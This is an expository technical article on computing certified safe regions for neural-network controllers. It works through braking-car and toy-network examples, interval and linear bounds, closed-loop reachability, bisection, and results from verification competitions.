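# Mapping the region of inputs where a learned controller's safety can be certified

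## What a certified region is and why a yes/no verdict is not enough

A certified region is the set of conditions under which someone has proved that an automatically controlled machine stays safe. These conditions may be the machine's starting positions and speeds, the readings that reach its controller, or features of its surroundings, such as the speed of other traffic. The machine may well be safe outside the region too, but nobody has proved it. Researchers in control engineering and in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, now compute such regions for controllers that contain neural networks. Testing alone cannot establish that such a controller is safe, because its inputs vary continuously and each test covers only one value.

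### The braking car

A car that must brake before an obstacle is about the simplest case in the literature. The *controller* is the component that turns measurements into commands, here a trained network that receives a camera image and the car's speed and outputs a braking force. The *plant* is the physical system it controls, here the car. The two form a *closed loop*, in which each takes the other's output as its input. Braking changes the distance to the obstacle, which changes the image, which changes the next braking command. The *safety requirement* specifies the states that the loop must never enter. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024), the car must stop before its distance to the obstacle reaches zero. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025), which treats a similar car, sets a minimum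 allowed distance of 5 metres.

The state of this car consists of its distance *d* and its speed *v*. Cai and colleagues study distances from 0 to 60 metres and speeds from 0 to 30 metres per second. Every 0.05 seconds, the distance decreases by the speed times 0.05, and the speed decreases by the deceleration times 0.05.

Suppose an engineer uses a verifier, a program that tries to prove a requirement for all cases at once, to check whether the controller is safe on this whole domain. The answer has to be "unsafe", because in one corner of the domain the car is a metre from the obstacle and moving at 108 kilometres an hour, and no controller can prevent a collision. A car that decelerates at a rate *b* needs *v*²/(2*b*) metres to stop from speed *v*, a formula that *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) derives for robots. Braking hard, at 8 metres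 per second squared, the car needs 56 metres to stop from top speed.

A verifier searches for any input that breaks the requirement and stops when it finds one, so a single bad point is enough to make the verdict "unsafe". *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a toy network with two inputs between 0 and 1 whose output should never be negative. The input (1, 0) produces a negative output, so the whole square is judged unsafe. The paper also points out that two networks can get the same "unsafe" verdict even if one fails only in a small patch around the counterexample and the other fails in many places.

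The difference can be calculated for an idealised car with no delays, whose brakes are either off or fully on, at 8 metres per second squared. Controller A brakes everywhere in the domain. Controller B holds its speed until the obstacle is 10 metres away and then brakes fully. A verifier returns "unsafe" for both, although A stops in time from 69% of the domain's area and B from only 40%. A succeeds from every state with *v*² < 16*d*, and no controller could do better with these brakes. B fails from any distance if the car starts at more than 12.6 metres per second.

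### Safe, unsafe and undecided

The alternative is to return a map. Here *X* is the domain, and *S* is the set of starting states in *X* from which no possible run breaks the requirement. One starting state can lead to many runs because the weather or the appearance of the vehicle ahead changes the image. A starting state therefore belongs to *S* only if the car stops without crashing under every such variation. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) makes a related distinction between states that must reach a given set and states that may reach it.

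For the idealised car *S* follows from a formula. With a real network in the loop it generally does not, and a method returns three sets in its place:

- the certified region *C*, which certainly lies inside *S*;
- the part shown unsafe, where the method has found failures;
- the undecided region, which is everything else.

*Coverage* is the volume of *C* divided by the volume of *X*. An *inner approximation*, such as *C*, is guaranteed to lie inside the true set, while an *over-approximation* is guaranteed to contain it. The scheme dates back to at least 1993. *A Set Membership Approach to Discovering Feature Relevance* (2022) recounts that Jaulin and Walter published a procedure that year for sorting boxes into those inside a set, those outside it and small boundary boxes that it cannot classify.

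A safety proof usually needs both kinds of approximation. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) compute, for each time step, a set containing every state the closed loop could be in at that step. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the starting set is safe. The sets also include states the loop cannot reach, so some safe starting states fail the test, but no unsafe one passes. Over-approximating the reachable states therefore gives an inner approximation of the safe starting states.

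If the certified region is inexact, it must err by leaving out safe states rather than including unsafe ones. An operator will let the network drive without further checks inside the region, so one failing state there can mean a crash. Leaving out a safe state means the controller can be used in fewer situations.

Cai and colleagues drew such a map for their car. They divided the domain into a grid of 100 by 100 cells, each 0.6 metres wide and 0.3 metres per second high, and ran 5,000 simulations from random points in each cell. In 3,463 cells, at least one run failed. They proved another 2,669 cells safe, a coverage of 27%, but the proofs used an image-generating network in place of the real camera, and they acknowledge that this guarantees nothing about the real world. The remaining 3,868 cells were undecided, so the number of wholly safe cells could be anywhere from 2,669 to 6,537.

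"Shown unsafe" has two meanings in this literature. In the braking map, a single crash marks a whole cell as unsafe, although other starts in that cell may be safe. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (2022), a survey of methods that map the parameters of probabilistic models, divides a domain into accepting, rejecting and unknown parts. A region is rejecting only if every point in it fails, and a mixed region stays unknown until the algorithm splits it. Given the same facts, the second convention classifies less of the domain as unsafe and leaves more of it undecided.

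The braking map shows why an undecided cell is not necessarily unsafe. When Cai and colleagues analysed one control step at a time, they could not prove any cell safe, not even the one where the car is 60 metres from the obstacle and almost standing still. Such a car moves at most 1.5 centimetres in one step. But the analysis rounds the result outwards to whole cells, so it counts the neighbouring cell as reached, then the next one, and eventually the obstacle. For the same car and controller, analysing two steps as one unit meant rounding less often and certified 384 cells, and analysing three steps as one unit certified the 2,669.

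Akinwande and colleagues later proved 1,116 of the 3,868 undecided cells safe. One of their arguments doesn't require analyzing the network. The braking command cannot be negative, so the car always slows at least as much as it would from drag alone. If drag alone would stop the car short of the obstacle, the cell is safe whatever the network does.

A worse controller can even produce a better-looking map. Cai and colleagues lowered the rate at which the network issues commands, which made the car slightly more dangerous but also reduced the number of roundings:

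| Map of the braking car (10,000 cells) | Shown unsafe | Certified safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, 20 commands per second | 3,463 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| The same map after Akinwande and colleagues | 3,463 | 3,785 | 2,752 |
| Cai and colleagues, 10 commands per second | 3,521 | 5,739 | 740 |
| Cai and colleagues, 5 commands per second | 3,617 | 6,035 | 348 |

Coverage therefore depends on both the controller and the verification method, so comparing two controllers by coverage makes sense only if the method was equally tight on both.

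Certification normally leaves some states undecided. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models: Faster Than Ever* (2016) calls full coverage unrealistic and suggests aiming for about 95%. When the region is divided into boxes, the border of the safe set is usually a curve, such as *v*² = 16*d*, and some boxes straddle it however small they are. A system can still be allowed to operate in undecided states. In the robot system of *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), the network acts freely inside the certified region, and outside it a runtime check replaces only unsafe actions.

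### Network inputs, starting states and operating parameters

Papers on certified regions do not all map the same thing, and a percentage means little until one knows what the axes are.

Some methods map the *inputs of the network*, together with a requirement on its output. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes a robot that steers by laser range readings and can go forward, left or right. When an obstacle is straight ahead, the robot must never choose "forward" for any reading within the bounds of sensor noise. This is an *open-loop property* because it covers only one decision, not the plant or anything that happens afterwards.

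Others map the *starting states* of the closed loop, as in the braking grid. *Data-based Low-conservative Nonlinear Safe Control Learning* (2026) reports a certified box for a mechanism in which a motor moves a link. The box covers states with the motor within 8.79 degrees of its rest position and moving at up to 71.5 degrees per second, and the link within 3.57 degrees of its rest position and moving at up to 12.8 degrees per second. A looser theorem, applied to the same data, certified a box of the same shape with each side 5.34 times shorter. Because the boxes have four dimensions, the smaller one has roughly 1/800 of the volume, so a coverage figure can fall much more sharply than the region's widths.

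The third kind of map has *operating parameters* on its axes, quantities that the designer does not control and that vary from one occasion to the next. *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (2017) lists them for emergency braking in a line of cars, where the collision-free range depends on separations, speeds, braking profiles and reaction times. The distinction between operating parameters and starting states is not sharp. *NNV* (2020), which presents a verification tool of that name, tests a cruise-control network against a range of initial speeds of the car in front. That speed is formally part of the starting state, but for the driver it is a traffic condition. For lead speeds between 29 and 30 metres per second, the tool returned "safe" with a linear model of the cars and "unsafe" with a nonlinear one. A map over distance and speed holds only for the parameter values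 used to make it. If a wet road halves the braking of the idealised car to 4 metres per second squared, the share of states from which controller A stops in time falls from 69% to 49%.

Confusing the first kind of map with the second is the most serious mistake. A sensible-sounding open-loop requirement for controller B is to command full braking whenever the obstacle is within 10 metres. B meets this requirement for every input, so its whole input map is certified. But a car that starts 60 metres away at 20 metres per second holds its speed for 50 metres, brakes as required, and hits the obstacle at 15.5 metres per second. Braking at once would have stopped it within 25 metres. The input map has 100% coverage, even though only 40% of starting states are safe.

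The same gap appears in real systems. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the closed loop of an aircraft collision-avoidance system and found collisions. Others had mostly studied the system's networks through open-loop properties.

Conversely, a network can break an open-loop property without causing an accident. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), a learned car controller did not crash in simulations from 1,000 starts among braking cars. The verifier still found 11,059 regions of inputs in which the controller broke the rule for single decisions. Simulating one representative input from each region produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 when the other cars braked hard. The 1,000 tests had therefore missed thousands of inputs that lead to crashes, but more than half of the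 violations caused no crash in ordinary traffic.

### The flight envelope and today's methods

Aviation has used such maps for decades. An aircraft's flight envelope is a region in a diagram of airspeed against load factor, the ratio of lift to weight. The Federal Aviation Administration (2002) requires a large aeroplane's structure to be strong enough at every combination on and within the boundary, and derives the aircraft's structural operating limits from the same diagram. Helicopters have something closer to a map of starting states. The eCFR's *Height-velocity envelope* rule, part of the US federal regulations, concerns the combinations of height and forward speed from which no safe landing is possible after an engine failure. These aviation maps rely on different evidence from a learned controller's certified region. Embry-Riddle's textbook chapter *Flight Maneuvers & Gusts* calls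 for a systematic combination of flight and ground tests to verify an aircraft's capabilities. Tests check chosen points, and engineers rely on the physics being smooth enough to infer what happens between them. That inference is much less justified for a trained network, which is why researchers are interested in proofs that hold for whole sets.

Some methods divide the domain into boxes and bound what can happen from each. Others, called falsification methods, search for failing runs. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) note in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that falsification gives no guarantee if it finds no failures. A third family estimates the region from random samples, with a statistical confidence level. A fourth looks for an *invariant set*, which the closed loop never leaves once inside. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) bases its case for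 regulatory approval on such sets, because a run that starts in an invariant set with no forbidden states stays safe.

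## How a single box of states is proved safe

Methods that divide the domain into boxes run the same test on every box. The test bounds the commands the network can issue from anywhere in the box, then computes where the plant can go under those commands. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang and Johnson, 2018) presented one of the first such methods for whole closed loops. Xiang and Johnson call bounding the network's commands the key step, since control engineers already had good tools for the plant.

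### Bounding the network's output

A network consists of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant to get a number *z*, and applies an activation function to *z*. Most verification work deals with the rectified linear unit, ReLU(*z*), which equals *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise.

Two neurons are enough to show where the difficulty lies. Take the toy controller

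*N*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(2*x* − 1), for *x* between 0 and 1,

and require its output to be at least 0.3. Up to *x* = 0.5 the second neuron outputs 0, so *N*(*x*) = *x*. Beyond that, *N*(*x*) = *x* − (2*x* − 1) = 1 − *x*. The graph is a tent with a peak of 0.5, and the requirement holds exactly for *x* between 0.3 and 0.7. With hundreds of neurons and several inputs nobody can read the answer off like this, and a verifier has to bound the output instead.

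The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which replaces every number in the calculation with a range. On the box [0.5, 0.625], the first neuron outputs between 0.5 and 0.625 and the second between 0 and 0.25. The difference therefore lies between 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 and 0.625 − 0 = 0.625. The true range is [0.375, 0.5]. Every point of the box satisfies the requirement, but the bound, though correct, is too loose to prove it. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats the two terms as if *x* could differ between them. For example, a difference of 0.25 would need *x* = 0.5 in the first term and *x* = 0.625 in the second.

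Linear relaxation avoids much of this loss by carrying formulas in *x* through the network instead of bare ranges. The kink in the ReLU is the only obstacle. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on the verifier α,β-CROWN, give the usual way round it. If *z* ranges from *ℓ* to *u* on the box, then:

- if *u* ≤ 0, ReLU(*z*) = 0;
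- if *ℓ* ≥ 0, ReLU(*z*) = *z*;
- if *ℓ* < 0 < *u*, α*z* ≤ ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *ℓ*)/(*u* − *ℓ*), for any α between 0 and 1.

A neuron is linear on the box, and its bounds are exact, if its *z* has the same sign everywhere on the box. If *z* can change sign, the neuron is *unstable*, and the verifier encloses its bent graph between two straight lines. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, and the lower line passes through the kink.

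The verifier then works from the output back to the input. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons. For a lower bound, it replaces each neuron with a positive weight by its lower line and each neuron with a negative weight by its upper line. It then substitutes the formula for *z* in terms of the previous layer, and repeats both steps until only the network's inputs are left. The resulting linear function is easy to minimize because its minimum on a box is at a corner. The ranges from *ℓ* to *u* can be found with the same procedure, treating each neuron as if it were the output. Li and colleagues compare the computation needed for one such pass to that of a gradient calculation in training.

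On [0.5, 0.625] both neurons of the toy controller are stable, so the substitution gives 1 − *x*. Its minimum on the box is 0.375, so the box is safe. On the larger box [0.3, 0.7] the second neuron is unstable, with *z* between −0.4 and 0.4. The neuron's upper line is 0.5*z* + 0.2, which equals *x* − 0.3, so *N*(*x*) ≥ *x* − (*x* − 0.3) = 0.3. A single pass certifies the whole safe interval, which interval arithmetic can only approach by repeatedly halving the domain.

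| Box | True range of *N* | Interval arithmetic | Linear, α = 0 | Linear, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.5, 0.625] | [0.375, 0.5] | [0.25, 0.625] | [0.375, 0.5] | [0.375, 0.5] |
| [0.3, 0.7] | [0.3, 0.5] | [−0.1, 0.7] | [0.3, 0.7] | [0.3, 0.5] |
| [0, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [−1, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 0.5] |

The slope α can be chosen freely, and a good choice can tighten a bound considerably, as the upper limits in the last two rows show. α,β-CROWN tunes the slopes of all unstable neurons together by gradient ascent.

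Sometimes no choice of slopes gives a good enough bound. For example, if the toy network has a third neuron, so that its output is *N*(*x*) + ReLU(2*x* − 1.5), the true minimum over the box [0.25, 1] is 0.25, but the best lower bound from the lines above is only 0.083. α,β-CROWN can then *branch on a neuron*, treating the cases 2*x* − 1 ≤ 0 and 2*x* − 1 ≥ 0 separately. The second neuron is linear in each case, and the lower bound rises to 0.25 in both. With one input, this is the same as cutting the box at 0.5, but with several inputs the border between the two cases usually runs through the box at an angle. The verifier then keeps the box whole and adds the condition to the calculation with a penalty weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, which it also tunes.

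Branching on every unstable neuron eventually gives an exact answer for a ReLU network, but *k* unstable neurons can produce 2^*k* cases. The verification problem is NP-complete (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*), so probably no method stays fast on every network. In practice, α,β-CROWN first looks for a counterexample, then tries a single bounding pass, and splits only if both are inconclusive. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of sub-boxes at once. If time runs out before every piece is settled, the verifier returns "unknown" and the box stays undecided.

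### Closing the loop

A bound on one command covers only one decision. To cover a whole run, Xiang and Johnson alternate between the controller and the plant:

1. Bound the commands that the network can issue from the current set of states.
2. Compute a set that contains every state the plant can enter under those commands by the next control step.
3. Check whether this set overlaps the unsafe set. If it doesn't, make it the current set and start again.

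If no overlap occurs up to the last step, every run from the original box is safe for that length of time. A continuous plant keeps moving between commands, so the second stage also has to cover the moments in between.

Sasaki and colleagues report on the 2026 round of ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition whose neural-network category tests tools on closed loops. In one case, a car follows another at a distance of 79 to 100 metres, and the car in front suddenly brakes. The follower's network has five layers of 20 neurons and issues a command every 0.1 seconds. For 5 seconds, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the follower travels in 1.4 seconds at its current speed. Proving this takes 50 rounds of the procedure, one for each command. All four participating tools did so, in 0.12 to 3.2 seconds.

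The fastest of them, immrax, analysed a slightly different loop, in which the network reacts continuously rather than every 0.1 seconds. This difference can change the result. For a pendulum whose controller acts every 0.05 seconds, the other three tools proved that the pendulum reaches its target range in time and stays there for the rest of the second. When the controller reacts continuously, the pendulum arrives too late, and immrax found a run that shows this.

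### Why the sets grow

The computed sets tend to grow faster than the true ones, even if the bounds on the network are perfect. An important cause is that the analysis does not keep track of which command goes with which state.

Let *x* be the level of a tank that loses 0.4 units of water per step, and let the toy controller set the inflow. The next level is *x* + *N*(*x*) − 0.4. From any level between 0.5 and 0.625, this is *x* + (1 − *x*) − 0.4 = 0.6, and the level then stays at 0.6. Now suppose the analysis tracks only the range of the level, initially [0.5, 0.625], and the range of the inflow, initially [0.375, 0.5]. It has to allow for a high level together with a high inflow, although the controller adds less water the fuller the tank is. The computed range of levels grows to [0.475, 0.725], then [0.35, 0.825], [0.125, 0.925] and [−0.2, 1.025]. By the fourth step the analysis can't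 rule out that the tank runs dry, even though the range of the inflow was exact at every step.

Linear bounds help here too, provided the analysis passes the inflow's formula to the plant and not just its range. When the inflow is written as 1 − *x*, the level cancels and the result is 0.6.

With two or more variables, the analysis loses more precision because it puts a new box around the reachable states after each step. Suppose the plant turns a square set of states by 45 degrees per step. The smallest upright box around the turned square is 1.41 times as wide as the square. After eight steps, the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. The rounding to whole grid cells in the braking map of Cai and colleagues was an error of this kind, which is why analysing several steps as one unit helped so much.

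The competition tools reduce both losses by using more flexible shapes. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes, which are sets with curved outlines described by polynomials. CROWN-Reach, which builds on α,β-CROWN, uses Taylor models, which express the current state as a polynomial in the starting state plus a small error interval. It combines these with the linear bounds on the network, which preserves much of the link between state and command. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the plant.

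When this isn't enough, the tools cut the starting box into pieces or settle for a smaller one. Sasaki and colleagues collected results that show how much the certified region for the same controller can differ between tools. In a quadrotor case, the drone starts with its three position coordinates and three velocities each anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, and must reach a given height. CORA proved this for the whole box in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach also proved it, but needed 1,024 pieces and almost an hour. JuliaReach proved it only for a box with sides 100 times shorter, which in six dimensions has a trillionth of the volume.

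Frequent commands make this worse because each one can add error. A controller that balances a pole on a cart acts every 0.02 seconds, so a 10-second run has 500 steps. On this task, CORA certified a starting box with sides 40% of the intended length, which is under 3% of the volume, and CROWN-Reach was inconclusive. In a spacecraft-docking case, simulated runs look stable, but CORA's reachable set "explodes over time". JuliaReach could prove that case safe only after the range of starting speeds was halved in both directions. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety requirement, a speed limit that rises with the distance to the other craft, because it is nonlinear in the position and velocity coordinates.

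How the network was trained also affects how hard it is to verify. For a robot driving around an obstacle, the competition supplies one controller trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and another trained on sets of states instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the other. JuliaReach couldn't verify the ordinary one.

### Working backwards from failure

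Forward analysis has to start afresh for every box in the map. One can also start from the unsafe set and ask which states lead into it. Rober, Everett and colleagues (2022), in *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops*, do this for plants with linear dynamics. For each step back in time, they

- ignore the network and put a box around all states from which *some* command within the actuator's limits leads into the target set;
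- bound the network's command on this box between two linear functions;
- keep the states from which a command between these two functions leads into the target.

The states kept become the target for the step before. Because the bounds are loose, the result may include states that would not fail, but it contains every state that would. Any state outside it is therefore certified safe for that number of steps.

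Suppose the tank fails when its level falls to 0, and the valve can deliver between 0 and 0.5 units per step. If the valve stayed shut, any level up to 0.4 would lead to failure in one step. On [0, 0.4] the toy controller's output is exactly *x*, so the next level is 2*x* − 0.4, and only levels up to 0.2 fail. The next step back uses "0.2 or lower" as the target. With the valve shut, any level up to 0.6 leads there. On [0, 0.6] the second neuron is unstable and the lower bound on the inflow is 2*x*/3, so the method keeps every level up to 0.36 as possibly unsafe. The true limit is 0.3, so the levels between 0.3 and 0.36 are left out of the certified region even though they are safe for two steps. If the method first cuts [0, 0.6] at 0.5, both neurons are stable in each part and the computed limit is exactly 0.3.

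Rober and colleagues found that dividing these boxes of candidate states is not enough over many steps. Dividing them tightens the bounds for the step under analysis, but the steps between there and the failure still rely on bounds that must hold for a whole earlier set. They therefore also divided the unsafe set and worked back from each part separately, which keeps all the later sets small. For the same computing time, the combination had nearly ten times less error than either kind of division alone.

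A safety result for a fixed number of steps does not cover the steps after that. As the analysis goes further back, the true limit for the tank rises from 0.3 to 0.35, then to 0.375, and so on towards 0.4. A tank that starts at 0.39 lasts five steps and runs dry at the sixth. Forward analysis has the same limitation. Proofs for unlimited time need an invariant set, which researchers usually get from Lyapunov or barrier functions.

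As with the braking car, the map of inputs differs from the map of starting states. The open-loop requirement holds for inputs in [0.3, 0.7], whereas the tank never runs dry if it starts at any level in [0.4, 1].

### How large the networks are

For networks on their own, the best evidence comes from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition whose organisers run all the tools on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN came first, settling 2,575 problems in the main track, 1,493 with a proof and 1,082 with a counterexample. It also notes that the best tools are converging on the same combination of linear bounds, branching and graphics processors. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports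 that α,β-CROWN won again a year later, among 13 tools. Second place went to Vibecheck, which its makers had built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

The networks in the 2026 competition have between about 100 and 138 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The upper figure is easy to misread, because the largest networks come with very small or very particular sets of inputs:

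| Networks in VNN-COMP 2026 | Parameters | Inputs | What one problem covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | the whole bounded state space |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | ranges of aircraft states |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | one image, each pixel changed by up to 1/255 |
| Indoor object recognition | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | one view, camera moved by about a hundredth of a millimetre |
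| VGG-16, image classification | 138 million | 150,528 | one image, with changes to between one pixel and all of them |

A map of starting states needs proofs like those in the first row, which together cover an entire domain. The networks in that row are tens of thousands of times smaller than the one in the last row. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, appear in the table only in small versions with two or three layers.

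Progress on small networks has been clear. Each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks has 300 neurons, and the original attempts at proofs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds per problem.

Networks in closed loops are smaller still. Those in the 2026 ARCH-COMP have at most a thousand neurons in at most five hidden layers, and at most 12 inputs. Sasaki and colleagues contrast this with the much larger networks that tools can analyse in isolation, and suspect that the repeated interaction between network and plant explains the difference. The four tools proved, refuted and left open essentially the same cases as in 2025 (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). The main change was speed, with JuliaReach cutting its time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

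A proof also depends on the verifier software working correctly. In the 2025 VNN-COMP, α,β-CROWN had no incorrect results. SobolBox, which estimates a network's output range from sample points and can therefore underestimate it, had 55 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. When the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the requirement's limits by up to a millionth, SobolBox's count rose to 437 and CORA's rose from 2 to 20. Kaulen and colleagues had added this tolerance because the same input can give slightly different outputs on different hardware. Most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds. The toy controller's bound of exactly 0.3 on [0.3, 0.7] would leave no room for rounding error, so an engineer would be wise to require a small margin before adding a box to the certified region.

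## Partitioning and bisection

A test for a single box becomes a map when an algorithm runs it over the whole domain and cuts up every box that it cannot settle. If each cut halves a box, engineers call the procedure *bisection*:

1. Put the whole domain on a list as one box.
2. Take a box off the list and bound what can happen from it.
3. If the bound shows that every point in the box is safe, add the box to the certified region. If it shows that every point fails, add the box to the unsafe region.
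4. If it shows neither, halve the box and put both halves on the list, unless the box has already reached a chosen minimum width. In that case the box stays undecided.
5. Repeat until the list is empty.

Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2018), in *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks*, use nearly the same loop to answer a yes/no question, so theirs stops and returns "uncertain" at the first minimum-width box it cannot prove safe. To produce a map, the loop must continue past that box. Some algorithms described in the survey *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* instead stop once they have classified a chosen share of the domain.

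The verdict for each box does not depend on the other boxes, so an engineer can stop the algorithm early and keep everything certified so far, or divide the boxes among many processors.

### A worked run

Take the toy controller *N*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(2*x* − 1) again, with *x* between 0 and 1 and a required output of at least 0.3. With interval arithmetic as the test and a minimum width of 1/16, the run goes like this:

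| Width | Boxes tested | Safe | Unsafe | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | none | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2 | none | none | 2 |
| 1/4 | 4 | none | [0, 0.25] | 3 |
| 1/8 | 6 | [0.375, 0.5] | [0.875, 1] | 4 |
| 1/16 | 8 | [0.3125, 0.375], [0.5, 0.5625], [0.5625, 0.625] | [0.8125, 0.875] | 4 |

After 21 tests, the map shows 31.25% of the domain as certified safe, 43.75% as unsafe and 25% as undecided. The true safe share is 40%. The four undecided boxes are undecided for two different reasons:

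| Box | True range of *N* | Computed range | Why it is undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.3125] | [0.25, 0.3125] | [0.25, 0.3125] | the border at 0.3 runs through it |
| [0.625, 0.6875] | [0.3125, 0.375] | [0.25, 0.4375] | loose bound; the whole box is safe |
| [0.6875, 0.75] | [0.25, 0.3125] | [0.1875, 0.375] | the border at 0.7 runs through it |
| [0.75, 0.8125] | [0.1875, 0.25] | [0.125, 0.3125] | loose bound; the whole box is unsafe |

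No test can settle a box that the border runs through. Linear relaxation gives exact bounds on the other two boxes, so using it would settle them and change the result to 37.5% safe, 50% unsafe and 12.5% undecided.

Smaller boxes also help, but the computed range can still be too wide. To the right of 0.5, interval arithmetic always computes a range three times as wide as the true one. At every box width from 1/8 down, it leaves four boxes undecided: the one containing 0.7, both of its neighbours, and the one containing 0.3. The undecided share is therefore four times the box width. Xiang and colleagues prove more generally that the excess width of the computed range is at most a constant times the box width, so halving the box width halves this bound. The constant is a product over all the layers, however, and can be very large for a deep network.

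In the run above, a box counts as unsafe only if every point in it fails. If one failing point were enough, as in the braking map, testing the corners of the four undecided boxes would move three of them into the unsafe region. The same controller and bounds would then give 62.5% unsafe and only 6.25% undecided.

### How the cost grows

A uniform grid of width 1/16 would have needed only 16 tests, fewer than bisection's 21, because bisection also tests the larger boxes that it then cuts. Bisection needs fewer tests at finer resolutions. At a width of 1/1024, it needs 69 tests and a uniform grid needs 1,024, because bisection cuts only the boxes around two points.

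With more variables, this advantage shrinks. The border of the safe set is a pair of points in the toy example, a curve in two dimensions and a surface in three. In *n* dimensions, a grid with *k* intervals per side has *k*^*n* boxes, and a flat border parallel to one face of the domain crosses about *k*^(*n*−1) of them:

| Variables | Boxes, 16 per side | Boxes along a flat border | Growth in border boxes when widths halve |
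|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | none |
| 2 | 256 | 16 | 2 times |
| 4 | 65,536 | 4,096 | 8 times |
| 6 | 16.8 million | 1.05 million | 32 times |
| 12 | 280 trillion | 18 trillion | 2,048 times |

Halving the box widths halves the undecided volume in every row. This takes only a few more tests with one variable, but with six it requires 32 times as many boxes along the border. Adaptive cutting avoids the work in the interior of the safe and unsafe regions, but not along the border.

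The idealised braking car has two variables, and its border, *v*² = 16*d*, crosses 191 cells of the 100 by 100 grid, or 1.9%. On a 200 by 200 grid it crosses 385 of 40,000, or 1.0%. If the trained controller's border is about as long, it accounts for few of the 3,868 cells that Cai and colleagues left undecided.

A search can stall while much of the space far from the border is still undecided. The survey *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* gives an example with one parameter, a model of five processes that must recover from a faulty state. A fast method based on interval-like bounds covered 64% of the parameter's range within milliseconds, but only another 2% in the rest of the hour. An exact solver covered 99% in 15 seconds, so most of what the fast method had left open was far from any border. The survey puts the fast method's practical limit at about 15 parameters, because the number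 of sub-regions grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With eight parameters, the method covered 80 to 90% of the space in roughly 100 to 1,000 seconds.

Closed loops add a cost of their own, since errors also grow over time. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, prove a bound on this growth for boxes that an interval method carries forward. Without disturbances, the distance between the box's edges and any true run inside it is, after time *t*, at most

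e^(*ct*) × (the distance at the start) + *ℓ*(e^(*ct*) − 1)/*c* × (the error in bounding the network).

Here *c* is the rate at which boxes expand under the closed loop, and *ℓ* measures how strongly the commands affect the plant. The effect of the starting width dies out if *c* is negative, but grows 148-fold in five seconds if *c* is 1 per second. Cancelling that growth by cutting only the starting box would require sides 148 times shorter, or about 480 million boxes with four variables.

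### Where to cut

How much computation an algorithm needs depends on how it cuts the domain. A uniform grid treats all parts of the domain and all variables alike. Halving the widest side of each box is also simple and keeps boxes compact, but the result depends on the units. The braking car's domain measures 60 metres by 30 metres per second, so distance is cut first. In kilometres and kilometres per hour it measures 0.06 by 108, so speed is cut first. The variables therefore need a common scale before their widths can be compared. Halving all sides at once avoids the choice, but it turns each undecided box into 2^*n* pieces for *n* variables, or 4 for two variables and 4,096 for twelve.

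It is often better to cut the variable that most influences the result. If only two of six variables matter, cutting those two into 16 intervals each gives 256 boxes, against 16.8 million for all six. A program can estimate the influence from gradients, which measure how much the output or its bound changes with each variable. *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2020) describes earlier methods of this kind, including one that picks the dimension using "shadow prices", a measure from optimisation theory. The CLIPPER algorithm (Akinwande and colleagues, 2026) takes the gradient of the safety bound at every state variable and every neuron in the unrolled closed loop, then cuts where the gradient is largest.

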